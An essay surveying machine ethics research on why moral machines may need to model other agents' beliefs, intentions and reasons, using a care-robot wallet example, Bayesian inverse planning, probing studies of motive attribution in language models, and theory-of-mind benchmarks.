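# Modelling other agents' minds and reasons as a requirement for moral reasoning by machines

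## The argument and its terms

Machine ethics is the study of how machines can behave ethically, rather than how people should behave when they build and use machines. Much of the work is about which principles a machine should follow and how to write them so that a computer can apply them. Some people in the field think that principles will not be enough. They argue that a machine can reason about right and wrong only if it models other agents as well as itself, representing what they believe, want and intend, and working out what happens when many of them act.

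A simple example shows why moral reasoning might require modelling other people's minds. A care robot looks after an old man who rarely leaves his flat. A neighbour comes in, takes two banknotes from a wallet on the kitchen table and leaves. She may be going to buy groceries he asked for, she may have mistaken his wallet for her own, which she had put down beside it, or she may be stealing. The robot's camera records much the same movements in each case, but the robot should do nothing about an errand, mention a mix-up, and tell the man and perhaps his family about a theft. A sharper camera would not help much, because the robot has to work out *why* she took the money. Mistakes in either direction do harm. For example, if the robot treats every errand as a theft, neighbours will soon refuse to shop for the man.

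### The terms

An *artificial moral agent* is a machine that makes moral decisions and acts on them, whether or not it is conscious or responsible for what it does. Some philosophers set a stricter standard. *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, for instance, ties moral agency to accountability. People who build such systems tend to accept a less demanding definition. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), where eight researchers each answer the field's critics, Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson describe an ethical machine as one that can make ethical decisions and act on them but lacks the qualities that make humans morally responsible. They see this lack as an advantage because the designers then remain to blame for the machine's bad behaviour.

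The thinner definition suits a question about capacities. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, complains that debates over whether machines could have free will or conscious experience have been of little practical use to designers. Without settling those debates, designers can still work on what a machine must represent and compute in order to choose well.

The philosopher James Moor distinguishes implicit from explicit ethical agents. An *implicit* ethical agent is a machine whose design keeps it from doing harm, such as a cash machine that checks the balance before it pays out. An *explicit* ethical agent works out for itself what it ought to do. The argument about other minds concerns explicit agents. It doesn't cover the cash machine, because the designers have already done whatever thinking about customers and thieves the job requires.

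*Theory of mind* is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use these to predict or explain their behaviour. The care robot has some theory of mind if it can attribute to the neighbour the false belief that the wallet is hers, and predict from this that she will be embarrassed and hand the money back. The word "theory" is a little misleading, since any system that does the attributing and predicting counts, whether it uses hand-written rules or a trained network.

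A *reason for action* is the consideration in the light of which an agent acts. Philosophers use the phrase in two senses, and an agent can have a reason in one sense but not the other. A *motivating* reason explains the act. On the standard account, which goes back to David Hume, it combines a belief with a favourable attitude: the neighbour wants to help, and believes that the man has asked her for groceries. A *normative* reason counts in favour of the act, whatever the agent had in mind. If the man asked for groceries last week and she has muddled the days, she still has her motivating reason, but the supposed request gives her no normative reason. A robot that considers only whether taking the money is justified will misjudge her as a thief, while one that considers only her motive will let her take money she shouldn't.

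An *intention* is what an agent aims to bring about, as an end or as a means, rather than what the agent only foresees. On a real errand, the neighbour intends the man to have food and intends to take the cash to pay for it. She may foresee that he will be short of money when the window cleaner calls that afternoon, but she does not aim at that. Somebody with a grudge against the window cleaner might take the same two banknotes to stop the man paying him.

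The last term, *maxim*, is used in Kant's ethics for the principle an agent acts on. A full statement of a maxim gives the act, the circumstances and the purpose. For the errand, the maxim might be "When a friend who cannot go out asks me to shop, I will take money from his wallet to pay for his food." For the theft, it might be "When nobody is watching, I will take money from a friend's wallet to spend on myself." The act is the same in both maxims, but the circumstances and purpose differ.

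Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, puts Kant's test into formal logic so that a computer can run it. The test applies to maxims, which Singh describes as the principles that agents understand themselves as acting on. Maxims are hard to state because it is hard to decide which circumstances to include. Suppose a man called John Doe writes his own name into his maxim, so that it covers only people called John Doe. Asking what would happen if everyone followed it is then close to asking what would happen if he did. Excluding his name as morally irrelevant requires a way of telling which circumstances are relevant, which Singh's system lacks and Singh leaves to future work.

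### The argument of 2000

Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser stated the argument early, in their 2000 article "Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent". Poulsen and colleagues credit the term "artificial moral agent" to a later book by Allen and Wendell Wallach, but it already appears in the article's title. Allen was a philosopher of science and mind who had worked mostly on animal cognition and had studied some artificial intelligence. In an interview in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), he recalls asking Varner, an ethicist colleague, what he calls a technical question, whether a machine could compute an ethical theory such as Kant's or Bentham's.

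Allen and Wallach later called this the top-down approach. The designer picks a theory, then asks what a machine would need to apply it. In the bottom-up approach, the machine acquires its values from examples or experience. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) trace the two labels to a series of papers beginning with the 2000 article. They relate the labels to two meanings of "values", which can refer to what people happen to prefer or to principles that someone could reasonably defend.

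Kant's categorical imperative, in its best-known form, permits people to act only on maxims that they could also will as universal laws. Allen, Varner and Zinser argued that a machine applying it would need a robust conception of its own psychology and of other people's, since without one it could not formulate reasons for action. They argued that the machine would also have to model its maxim's population-level effects, which many agents' choices produce together but no single choice would produce. They considered this far harder than forecasting the weather.

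Set out step by step, and loosened a little so that it does not mention Kant, the argument runs like this:

1. Moral tests apply to acts together with the reasons for them, and not to bare movements.
2. Whether an act passes such a test often depends on what other agents do, and what they do depends on their reasons.
3. Those other agents are many, and they respond to one another.
4. So a machine that applies a moral test needs models of many minds, and of how they interact.

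Most Kantians would accept the opening premise, about reasons and movements. The philosopher Elijah Millgram describes how recent Kantians turn the categorical imperative into a procedure. Its first step is to identify the maxim of the action, because the maxim is what the procedure tests. Kant's second formulation, which forbids treating people merely as means, also supports the premise. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) turns it into a rule for artificial agents, which it interprets as mainly requiring that everyone affected by an action be part of the action's goal. The old man is part of the errand's goal, but the theft involves him only as the owner of the wallet.

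The robot is testing its own maxim and presumably has access to its own goals, but it still has to consider other people's reasons. On the most natural reading, this is because the circumstances clause of its maxim can depend on them. Suppose the maxim is: "When a visitor steals from the man I look after, I will tell him, so that he can protect his money." "Steals" implies dishonesty, so the robot cannot tell whether its maxim applies until it has formed some view of the neighbour's reason. A maxim in purely physical terms ("when a hand removes banknotes from the wallet, I will tell him") would avoid this difficulty but pick out the wrong cases.

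One interpretation of Kant would remove the need for psychology. *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005) describes a formalist reading on which a machine sorts acts into forbidden, permissible and obligatory by checking their maxims for consistency. But this purely formal check may be vacuous. To judge a lying promise, for example, the machine needs facts about minds, such as what lenders would come to believe if such promises were common.

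The wallet case has only three parties, so the claim about numbers and interaction needs another example. Suppose that every care robot in a city adopts the physical maxim and reports every banknote that leaves a wallet. One such robot would be a nuisance, but a city full of them might lead neighbours to stop running errands and families to pay for services that neighbours used to provide for free. No single report produces that result. To predict it, a machine has to estimate how people who know about the robots will respond, and then how others will respond to those people. Stenseke calls this strategic dynamics and counts it among the features that make moral problems intractable, which roughly means that the computation soon takes more time than is realistically available.

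I think the weakest step in the argument is the one from "what they do depends on their reasons" to "the machine needs models of their minds".

Many things that depend on people's reasons can be predicted by cruder methods. A traffic engineer can predict the morning jam from last month's counts without attributing a belief to any driver. A defender of the requirement can reply that counts stop working when the situation is new, or when people change their behaviour because of the prediction. That reply works well for a city full of robots but less well for an ordinary day in one flat.

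### Beyond Kant

Little in the argument turns on Kant. A consequentialist judges acts by their results, and Bentham's version can be put as a sum. For each act open to the machine, add up over everyone it affects:

total = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

Intensity here is how good or bad the effect feels, say from 2 down to −2, and duration is in days. Now let the robot choose between calling the old man's daughter and keeping quiet, and let *p* be the probability that the neighbour is stealing. Say that a call that stops a thief is worth 6 (intensity 2 for three days), that a call that shames an honest neighbour is worth −4 (intensity −2 for two days), and that silence counts as zero. The value of calling is then

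6*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 4

and the robot should call only if *p* is above 0.4. The numbers are invented, but other plausible ones would also give a threshold on *p*, and *p* is a probability about somebody's intention. (The robot might take *p* from a table of past visits, which is the traffic engineer's method again. Such a table says nothing about what sets this neighbour apart from the average one.)

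Contractualists judge acts by principles that people could accept. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. The robot would have to consider how the old man could object to a rule of constant reporting, and how an honest neighbour could object to living under suspicion. This requires some grasp of how things look from each position, but it may not require a model of any particular person, since Scanlon has in mind the reasons that people in a given position typically have. So contractualism supports the argument, though it requires a less detailed model than the consequentialist's sum seems to need.

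Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, goes further and removes moral theory from the problem almost entirely by imagining a robot whose only rule is not to knock down a tower of soda cans that does not belong to its operator. The red tower belongs to someone else. A robot that believes whatever the operator says refuses to knock it over until the operator says that the robot's sensor is faulty and the tower is really green. An improved robot trusts its own sensors, so the operator claims that the owner has just given the tower away. A third design stops believing anyone who has given it a forbidden order. Nobody can trick this robot, but it is useless to honest people, because a user who forgot which tower was which can no longer explain the mistake.

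Briggs argues that the robot lacks a way to tell a deliberate wrong order from an accidental one. It would need to find out whether the operator knows the rule, realises that the command will bring the tower down, and, knowing both, still wants it done. The robot needs this information about the operator's knowledge and desires before its one moral rule can be of any use. The example shows a problem that better moral principles would not solve, though the robots are imaginary and the failure of three simple designs does not prove that every design without a theory of mind would fail.

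Briggs's paper comes from a symposium on moral cognition and theory of mind, held in Birmingham in July 2012. The symposium was part of a joint world congress of two learned societies, one for artificial intelligence and the simulation of behaviour (AISB) and one for computing and philosophy (IACAP). Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello edited the symposium's ten papers. Wallach and Allen contributed one on a robot taking a moral version of the Turing test. Catriona Kennedy wrote on a theory of mind for ethical software agents, and Bello and Selmer Bringsjord wrote on mindreading and the attribution of responsibility. A sister symposium, whose proceedings appeared as *The Machine Question*, was about who or what deserves moral consideration.

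In his part of the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, the roboticist Alan Winfield writes that he is convinced that ethical behaviour requires an agent, among other things, to model itself and other agents internally and to predict the consequences of its own actions and theirs. He offers no proof of this there, though he has tried the idea out on small robots. He wants to find out what cognitive machinery an explicitly ethical machine needs, but he is sceptical about the wisdom of putting artificial moral agents into the real world.

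### How strong is the claim?

The claim that moral machines must model other minds can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The modest version of the claim is that such models are *useful in some cases*. The wallet example is enough to establish this, and hardly anyone would deny it. But this version doesn't apply to a great many machines. In the same joint paper, Adam Poulsen argues that a care robot should reason about the values of the person it looks after, since otherwise it may fail to recognise that an elderly person needs company. He thinks a surgical robot doesn't need to do this, because it only has to be safe, and good design can ensure that.

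A stronger version is that a machine needs such models *to be competent across cases*. This is Briggs's position and the most natural reading of Winfield's. It is a claim about performance, so it would be false if somebody built a machine that responded well to errands, mix-ups, thefts and lies without representing what anyone believed or wanted. A simpler substitute might also work. The care robot could ask the old man whether he had sent the neighbour shopping. Asking helps, but as Briggs points out in the soda-can case, the robot must judge whether a speaker is trustworthy from what that same speaker tells it, and the old man may be forgetful or covering for a friend.

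The strongest version of the claim is that modelling other minds is part of what moral agency is. On this view, a machine that always did the right thing by looking up the answer in an enormous table would behave well without reasoning morally, and no record of good behaviour could show otherwise. Kantians can argue for something similar, because an agent that cannot represent a reason has no maxim to test. This argument most directly supports requiring a model of the agent's *own* reasons. Extending it to other people's reasons takes a further step, such as the point about "steals", which a critic can reject while accepting the Kantian account of maxims.

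Allen, Varner and Zinser's argument does not fit neatly into any of the three. They claim only that a machine needs a conception of its own and other people's psychology if it is to apply Kant's test. A designer who doesn't want to build a Kantian machine can accept this and still build a machine without that conception. To extend the requirement to all moral machines, someone would have to show that other ways of reasoning morally need a similar conception, starting with the consequentialist's *p* and the contractualist's objections.

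## How a machine can infer another agent's reasons

Suppose two neighbours have keys to an old man's flat. Each comes in on a Friday, takes two banknotes from his wallet and leaves. One spends the money on his shopping, and the other steals it. A robot with a record of past Fridays could predict both visits, including the number of banknotes taken, without being able to tell which neighbour was the thief.

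The shopper and the thief would act differently only if something about the day changed. If the man walked into the kitchen, the shopper would ask whether he wanted bread as well, while the thief would put the wallet down. If he had left a note saying that he needed nothing this week, the shopper would leave the money alone. If the wallet were empty, the shopper might pay for the food herself, and the thief might try the drawers. Knowing somebody's reason means knowing what they would do in many different circumstances. Most of these circumstances never arise, so even a perfect record of a person's behaviour can leave their reason uncertain.

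Researchers have tried two ways of inferring reasons from behaviour. One is to write down a theory of how people choose their actions, then work backwards from an action to the reasons that would have produced it. The other is to train a neural network on a lot of behaviour or text, without an explicit theory, and then test whether it attributes reasons sensibly.

### Planning in reverse

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) developed an explicit theory of how an observer infers the goals of figures moving through simple mazes. They compared this task with vision. A graphics program turns a scene into an image, and a viewer has to work back from the image to the scene. Similarly, a planner turns a goal into actions, and an observer has to work back from the actions to the goal.

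The forward half of the method is an ordinary planner. In the mazes, a figure can stay where it is or step to any free neighbouring square, and every move costs something until it reaches its goal. For each possible move, the planner works out the expected cost of getting to the goal from there. A perfect planner would always take the cheapest option. People don't, so the theory makes the better moves more likely instead of certain:

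P(action | goal, environment) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The value is the negative expected cost, and β measures how reliably the figure picks the best move. At β = 0 the figure moves at random, and at a high β it rarely strays from the shortest path.

The backward half is Bayes' rule. In its general form, with beliefs included, it reads:

P(goal and belief | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal and belief) × P(goal and belief)

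The last term is the prior, which is how likely each combination of goal and belief was before the observer saw anything. The middle term comes from the planner. The observer runs the planner once for each combination, finds how probable the observed actions would have been, and weights that probability by the prior. The models that Baker and colleagues tested leave belief out. They assume that the figure can see the whole maze, so its beliefs match the facts. Baker and colleagues only sketch how to drop that assumption.

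In one experiment, 16 people watched animations of "aliens" moving towards one of three marked objects, A, B or C, past a wall that was solid in some versions and had a gap in others. The animation paused at various points, and the viewers rated how likely each object was to be the alien's goal. When an alien went around a solid wall, viewers thought A and B about equally likely at first, since the same route led to both. When it took the same route around a wall with a gap, they rated B much lower, because an alien on its way to B would have gone through the gap. The only difference was an option the alien hadn't taken, and the planner explains why it changed the ratings.

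The best of the planning models, which allowed for an occasional change of goal, correlated with the viewers' judgments at 0.97. But a crude rule, that the alien is heading for whatever it last moved towards, reached 0.96. The two came apart mainly where the latest steps were ambiguous and only the earlier route gave the goal away. They came much further apart in another experiment, where 23 people saw an alien's past routes and predicted its route from a new starting point. A planning model that allowed for stops along the way correlated with their predictions at 0.96, and an extended version of the crude rule managed 0.54. This fits the defence of mental models against the traffic engineer's counts, which was that counts fail in new situations. (The correlations are with human judgments, though. They show that people reason roughly like this, which is weaker than showing that people are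 right.)

Moral cases usually involve goals about other people. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009) extended the method to such goals in *Help or Hinder*. Even young infants can tell whether one agent is helping or hindering another, for example in getting up a hill or opening a box. Their model makes the same kind of inference about figures in simple mazes by finding the goal that best explains how one figure acts when another is present. A robot could use the same idea to judge whether the neighbour's plan makes sense for somebody who wants the old man to eat.

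### The wallet in numbers

This example considers two candidate motives, theft and an errand, and leaves out the mix-up for now. Cash has gone missing from the flat before, so the robot starts with a probability of 0.25 for theft and 0.75 for an errand. With only two options, the planner's formula gives an action the probability 1 / (1 + e^(−βd)), where *d* is how much better that action is than the alternative and β is 1 in this example.

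The neighbour shuts the kitchen door before she opens the wallet. For a thief this lowers the risk of discovery, so say that shutting the door is 1 unit better than leaving it open. For a shopper it is a small waste of effort, 1 unit worse. The probability of shutting the door is then 0.73 for a thief and 0.27 for a shopper, and Bayes' rule gives:

P(theft | door shut) = (0.73 × 0.25) / (0.73 × 0.25 + 0.27 × 0.75) ≈ 0.47

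On her way out she takes the shopping list off the fridge. A shopper needs the list, so taking it is 2 units better than leaving it, with a probability of 0.88. For a thief it is 1 unit worse, with a probability of 0.27. Treating the two actions as independent once the motive is fixed:

P(theft | door shut, list taken) = (0.73 × 0.27 × 0.25) / (0.73 × 0.27 × 0.25 + 0.27 × 0.88 × 0.75) ≈ 0.22

With the values from the earlier example, the robot should ring the man's daughter only if the probability of theft is above 0.4. It would therefore have rung her when the door closed, but a few seconds later it would have judged the call unjustified. All the numbers are made up, but the procedure is real. The robot inferred that thieves shut doors from a description of what thieves want and what a closed door does.

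### Where the method breaks

If the robot allows for a mix-up again, seeing the neighbour take the banknotes does not help it distinguish this from theft. A thief wants the man's money and knows that the wallet is his, while a muddled neighbour wants her own money and believes that the wallet is hers. Both combinations of desire and belief make taking the banknotes equally probable, so the observation cancels out when the robot compares the two explanations using Bayes' rule. If it thought theft twice as likely as a mix-up before she took the money, it still thinks so afterwards. The models of Baker and colleagues could not represent the mix-up, because they give the neighbour true beliefs, and the wallet is in fact the man's.

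To distinguish what a person believes from what they want, an observer needs evidence of what that person could see. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which a figure crosses a campus to buy lunch from one of several food trucks. There are two places where trucks may be parked, and the display shades whatever the figure can't see at each moment. From a single walk, observers have to infer both which truck the figure wanted and where it thought the trucks were. Suppose the figure passes one truck, goes far enough to see the other parking place and then turns back to eat at the first truck. It presumably preferred another truck and hoped to find it there. The turn makes sense only if the figure thought that truck might be there and then saw that it wasn't. In the wallet case, the equivalent evidence would be that the neighbour's own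 wallet lay beside the other one and looked much the same.

People also plan badly, and the method's results depend on how badly the observer thinks they plan. In the wallet example, the closed door alone raised the probability of theft from 0.25 to 0.47. If the robot thinks the neighbour plans carefully and sets β at 3, the same door raises it to 0.87. At β = 0.2, it rises only to 0.29. The decision to ring the daughter therefore depends on how well the neighbour plans in general, which the robot has to learn or assume. Even in the mazes, the value of β that best matched people's judgments varied. It was 2 when they judged goals as they watched, and 0.5 when they judged them afterwards, having heard that scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go.

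Using a single β also assumes that every mistake is random. Mao and colleagues point out that people's rationality is limited by what they know, how much they can think about at once and how much time they have, and that current frameworks don't properly account for any of these limits. The old man's forgetful friend shuts every door behind her out of habit, so her mistakes follow a pattern. A robot that doesn't know about the habit will wrongly infer that she has a reason for shutting the doors.

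The hardest problem is that, as Baker and colleagues note, an infinite number of goals can explain any behaviour, and more complicated goals can always fit it better. If somebody walks home by an odd route, an observer can explain every turn by supposing an errand at every corner. Bayes' rule partly guards against this, because the observer can give a complicated goal a lower prior and favour it only if it explains a detour that would otherwise be a large coincidence. Repeated observations also help, since a person who passes the same corner from several starting points probably wants something there.

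But this method only ranks the descriptions that the designer put in. Candidate goals in a flat are not labelled with letters, as they were in the mazes. If "borrowing the money until Monday" is not on the robot's list, the robot cannot infer it, however much evidence it has. The neighbour's path through the kitchen also doesn't show whether she intends the window cleaner to go unpaid or only foresees it, a distinction that matters a great deal for blame.

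Some researchers therefore let a network learn the mapping from behaviour to mental states. ToMnet, which Rabinowitz and colleagues built in 2018, learned to predict what figures in a grid would do after watching a few of their moves. Mao and colleagues report that such networks may pick up some irrational human behaviour that planners miss, but need enormous amounts of data. According to the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger, ToMnet used 32 million examples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old baby. A baby would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day to learn in the same way.

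### What language models learn from text

Language models have a richer supply of examples, because novels, court reports and advice columns are full of sentences about what somebody did and why. A network that learns to predict such text may learn how people attribute motives, both fairly and unfairly. Its own attributions would then reflect those habits, along with whatever its later training rewards it for saying.

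Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, studied how motives are inferred when one act could have several. Their scenario comes from psychological research by Franziska Brotzeller and colleagues. Dr Bauer, a physician, learns that a colleague, Dr Schmitt, is billing a health insurer for treatments that never happened. Dr Bauer either keeps quiet or reports it to the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper. Readers then rate twelve statements about Dr Bauer's reasons from 1 to 6. The statements cover four motives: duty, concern for others, self-interest and the wish to harm or embarrass the colleague.

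In earlier work on the same scenario, five language models ranked Dr Bauer's moral character in the same order as people did. But they credited Dr Bauer with more duty and concern, and less self-interest and malice, than people did. Wu and Shi wanted to know why. A model might fail to detect malice, or it might detect malice but have learned in training not to mention it, and the ratings would look the same either way.

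To tell these apart, Wu and Shi examined Gemma 4 12B, a Google model whose internal workings anyone can inspect. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that scores some property of the text using a weighted sum of those numbers. Wu and Shi trained one probe for each motive on short texts about 70 everyday events. Each event came in four versions that differed only in the sentence giving the motive, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the background or the act. Three volunteers checked the texts and agreed with the intended motive 98% of the time.

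For each version of the story, Gemma then rated Dr Bauer while role-playing 200 invented survey respondents, whose ages and genders matched the human sample. Wu and Shi took the probe's score just before each rating, then put the scores and ratings on a common scale. On this scale, 1 is the level of texts that state the motive outright, and 0 is the level of texts that state an opposite one. They had preregistered their hypotheses and decision rule for the two versions in which Dr Bauer reports to the compliance office or to the authorities.

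| Motive | Compliance office: probe | Compliance office: rating | Authorities: probe | Authorities: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

For self-interest and intent to harm, the probe and the rating agree to within the margin of error, and both are close to zero. Wu and Shi conclude that the model has no hidden suspicion of malice, because the probe detects hardly any along the direction it measures. For duty and concern, the ratings are much higher than the probe's readings. The model even rated Dr Bauer higher on duty than it rated people in the texts that state duty as the motive.

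A low score means little if the probe can't detect malice, so Wu and Shi tested whether it could. When they added a sentence saying that Dr Bauer wanted to harm Dr Schmitt, the probe's score rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. A sentence that only gave Dr Bauer a grudge raised the score by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20. To test for self-interest, they added a sentence about the two doctors competing for the same position. This raised the rating by 0.50 but the probe's score by only 0.03, with a wide margin of error. The probe may therefore miss self-interest that a text only implies, so the finding for self-interest is less certain than the one for malice.

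The comparison with people used two of Brotzeller's samples: 125 people who read the events as happening in their own team, and 742 who read them as something they had heard about. When Dr Bauer reported, Gemma's ratings were 0.87 to 1.16 points higher than people's for concern for others, on a six-point scale, and 0.87 to 1.24 points lower for self-interest. Its ratings for intent to harm were 0.47 to 0.97 points lower in every version. When Dr Bauer kept quiet, Gemma's ratings were lower than people's on all four motives, so it was not simply more favourable to Dr Bauer in general. Four of Anthropic's Claude models, including Fable 5.1, showed much the same pattern when somebody reported.

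The difference was larger when people and the model used their own words. Brotzeller's team had asked 201 people why an insurance employee, Stephan or Stephanie, had reported colleagues for misleading customers or had kept quiet about it. Depending on the version, 8.5% to 16.3% of people mentioned wanting to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues. Gemma did so in at most 1% of its answers. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma's figure rose to between 55% and 93%, so the model could attribute malice but rarely did without a specific reason.

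Wu and Shi also tried changing the activations, a technique called steering. They took the average difference between texts that state a motive and texts that state its opposite, and added a fraction of it as the model was about to answer. Steering towards malice smoothly raised the ratings of malice and self-interest to about the human level, but it also raised the ratings of concern for others, which were already too high. The duty ratings hardly moved until Wu and Shi applied about 80% of the full difference, and then they dropped steeply. By the time they matched the human ratings, the ratings of concern for others had fallen far below the human level. No single adjustment reproduced the human pattern. Wu and Shi call this part exploratory, but it suggests that correcting one attributed motive may make others less accurate.

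Wu and Shi list four limitations. A probe measures one direction in the activations, so a model that scores near zero may still have information about the motive elsewhere. The comparison depends on where zero is set on the scale, although the main results held under two other choices. Wu and Shi wrote the training texts themselves with help from language models. They could look inside only one fairly small model, so they can't tell whether the same mechanism explains the Claude models' ratings. Wu had funding from Anthropic, which, according to the paper, played no part in the research.

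Internal measurements need careful interpretation because they may reflect a text's wording rather than its meaning. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, examined components that seem to be about morality in 14 models. Many of the features that separated moral prompts from neutral ones responded mostly to the word "morally" at the end of the prompt. Wu and Shi tested for a similar problem by including texts that deny a malicious motive in the same words used to state one, and the probe did not classify these texts as malicious.

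The human ratings record what people tend to think, which may be wrong. Dr Bauer is fictional and has no true motive to discover. Some people see hostility where there is none, and a model that matched the average human's suspicions would reproduce this error. In the wallet example, Gemma starts with a lower prior for theft and raises it quickly if told that the neighbour has a grudge. That could be a good way to treat neighbours. The model's excess attribution of duty and concern is harder to defend, because its stated view of a person goes beyond anything Wu and Shi could find behind it. Somebody who asked the model for a character reference would get a warmer one than its own internal evidence supported.

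### What right answers show

The best-known test of theory of mind is about a false belief. Sally puts a toy in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look. Most children can answer correctly by about age five. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects results for language models, which were already good several years ago. GPT-3.5 got 93% of one set of false-belief tasks right, about as many as a nine-year-old, and GPT-4 did as well as adults on stories involving sarcasm and white lies.

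Critics replied with the story of Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner for cues. *ToMBench* (2024), which introduced a broader set of tests, uses the horse's name for the worry that models pick up accidental patterns in the questions. A model that has seen thousands of stories about moved objects may have learned that the answer is usually the first container. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) gives this worry some support. Training by reward taught models with 7 billion parameters to track beliefs in readable steps. Models with 3 billion or fewer also became accurate, and their accuracy carried over to other tests, but their written reasoning shrank to almost nothing. Training on examples alone worked about as well. So a model could get a high score in very different ways, including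 some that may not involve simulating anybody's mind.

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, have a different complaint. They distinguish *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. In people the two go together, and tests for people can safely measure only the first. For language models that assumption may fail. Riemer and colleagues measure literal theory of mind by how far the predicted actions are from the real ones. For the functional kind they use regret, the reward that a player misses by not giving the best response to its partner:

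regret = Σ (best possible reward − reward received), summed over all rounds

Riemer and colleagues' main example is rock, paper, scissors against a partner who makes the same move 100 times in a row. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A player's regret is the number of points it misses by not making the best move, which is about 1 per round for random play. LLAMA-2 70B Chat, a model from Meta, predicted its partner's next move correctly 92% of the time, but its regret was still 0.86 per round, hardly better than random play. If it had played the winning reply to its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.12. LLAMA-3, the successor model, did better, but its regret was 0.24 even when the researchers gave it the partner's next move. A small program that learned from a table of past moves had a regret of 0.08.

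A model can also play well without predicting its partner well. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, trained in step-by-step reasoning, played almost perfectly against the same kind of partner while predicting only 64% of its moves. It then did badly in the same game against a partner that reacted to its moves. These models date from 2023 to early 2025, and far more capable ones have appeared since, so the scores provide little evidence about the models of late 2026. The distinction between making a prediction and using it doesn't depend on the scores, though. A care robot could correctly predict that ringing the daughter will humiliate the neighbour, and make the call anyway because the prediction plays no part in its choice.

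Riemer and colleagues agree that prediction alone can be enough when a person makes the decision and the machine only supplies information. A robot that told the family about the neighbour's visit and left the decision to them would be closer to that case. They also accept that a system can predict perfectly without any description of the other agent's mental state if it relies on something that happens to correlate with what the agent is considering, as the robot that knows about Fridays does. This doesn't matter for their purposes, because they define theory of mind by the problem it solves.

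Whether a machine understands people's reasons does seem to matter for moral purposes. Regret measures how well a player does for itself, so a confidence trickster who reads people skilfully and takes their savings would have excellent functional theory of mind. A player also doesn't need to understand any reasons to respond well to a partner who always plays "rock". Adapting to people is an improvement on only predicting them, but a machine could do both and still not know whether the neighbour was stealing.

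Haas, Bridgers and Manzini, with the philosopher Joshua May and other colleagues, distinguish moral *performance* from moral *competence* in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). Performance is giving morally appropriate answers, and competence is giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Tests of performance can't tell the two apart if a model has already read the standard dilemmas and the commentary on them. They call this the facsimile problem. They want tests to include questions that a model can't have seen and questions that steer it towards a wrong answer. They think competence is worth testing for because it is probably the best evidence that a model will continue to perform well at scale, where no set of test questions can cover every case.

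Their other proposal is to vary a scenario one detail at a time. UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of May's university, gives the example of lying to one's spouse, which is usually wrong but usually fine if it protects a surprise party. A competent model should change its answer if the lie protects a party, but not if the lie is told on a Tuesday instead of a Monday. Wording shouldn't change the answer either, but researchers have found models giving opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or open-ended. May doesn't think current systems have moral competence, though he allows that future ones might. What counts as relevant also differs somewhat between cultures, and better questions don't solve that problem.

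In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar similarly argue for assessing how well a model reasons instead of whether its verdict matches a person's. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues mixed the morally relevant features of a case with irrelevant details, and several models were worse than people at picking out the relevant ones. A care robot in a flat would also be surrounded by irrelevant details, so this test is closer to what it would face than a short paragraph about Sally and Anne.

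Varying one detail at a time would also distinguish the shopper from the thief, and it is how the gap in the wall revealed where the alien was going. Wu and Shi's data include a small test of this kind. To check that mentions of malice came from the grudge and not from just any extra sentence, they tried a sentence of the same length about the employee moving an armchair in his apartment. The armchair sentence had little effect on mentions of malice, as it should, but a large effect on mentions of duty. When the employee reported the problem inside the company, the share of Gemma's answers that mentioned duty rose from 35% to 72%. When he went to a newspaper, the share fell from 25% to 2%.

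## Why judging conduct requires beliefs and intentions

Grace is making coffee for a co-worker and finds a jar of white powder beside the machine. She spoons some into the cup, and the co-worker drinks it. The powder is either sugar or poison, and Grace may be right or wrong about which. That makes four versions of the story:

| | The powder is sugar and the co-worker is fine | The powder is poison and the co-worker dies |
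|---|---|---|
| Grace believes it is sugar | Innocent act | Accident |
| Grace believes it is poison | Attempted murder | Murder |

Grace makes the same movements in all four versions. A machine that recorded only her movements and the result could distinguish the versions by outcome, but not by what Grace believed. It would class the accident with the murder, and the attempted murder with serving an ordinary cup of coffee. Anyone who thinks these pairings are wrong already accepts that some moral judgments depend on what a person believed.

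### Belief and outcome in experiments

Psychologists have used stories like this one to study how people combine the two kinds of information. Young, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *The neural basis of the interaction between theory of mind and moral judgment*, scanned people's brains while they read and judged all four versions. They focused on the right temporoparietal junction, an area above and behind the right ear that earlier research had linked to thinking about beliefs. It was active in every version, including the innocent one, and most active for attempted harm, where the belief is the only thing wrong with the act.

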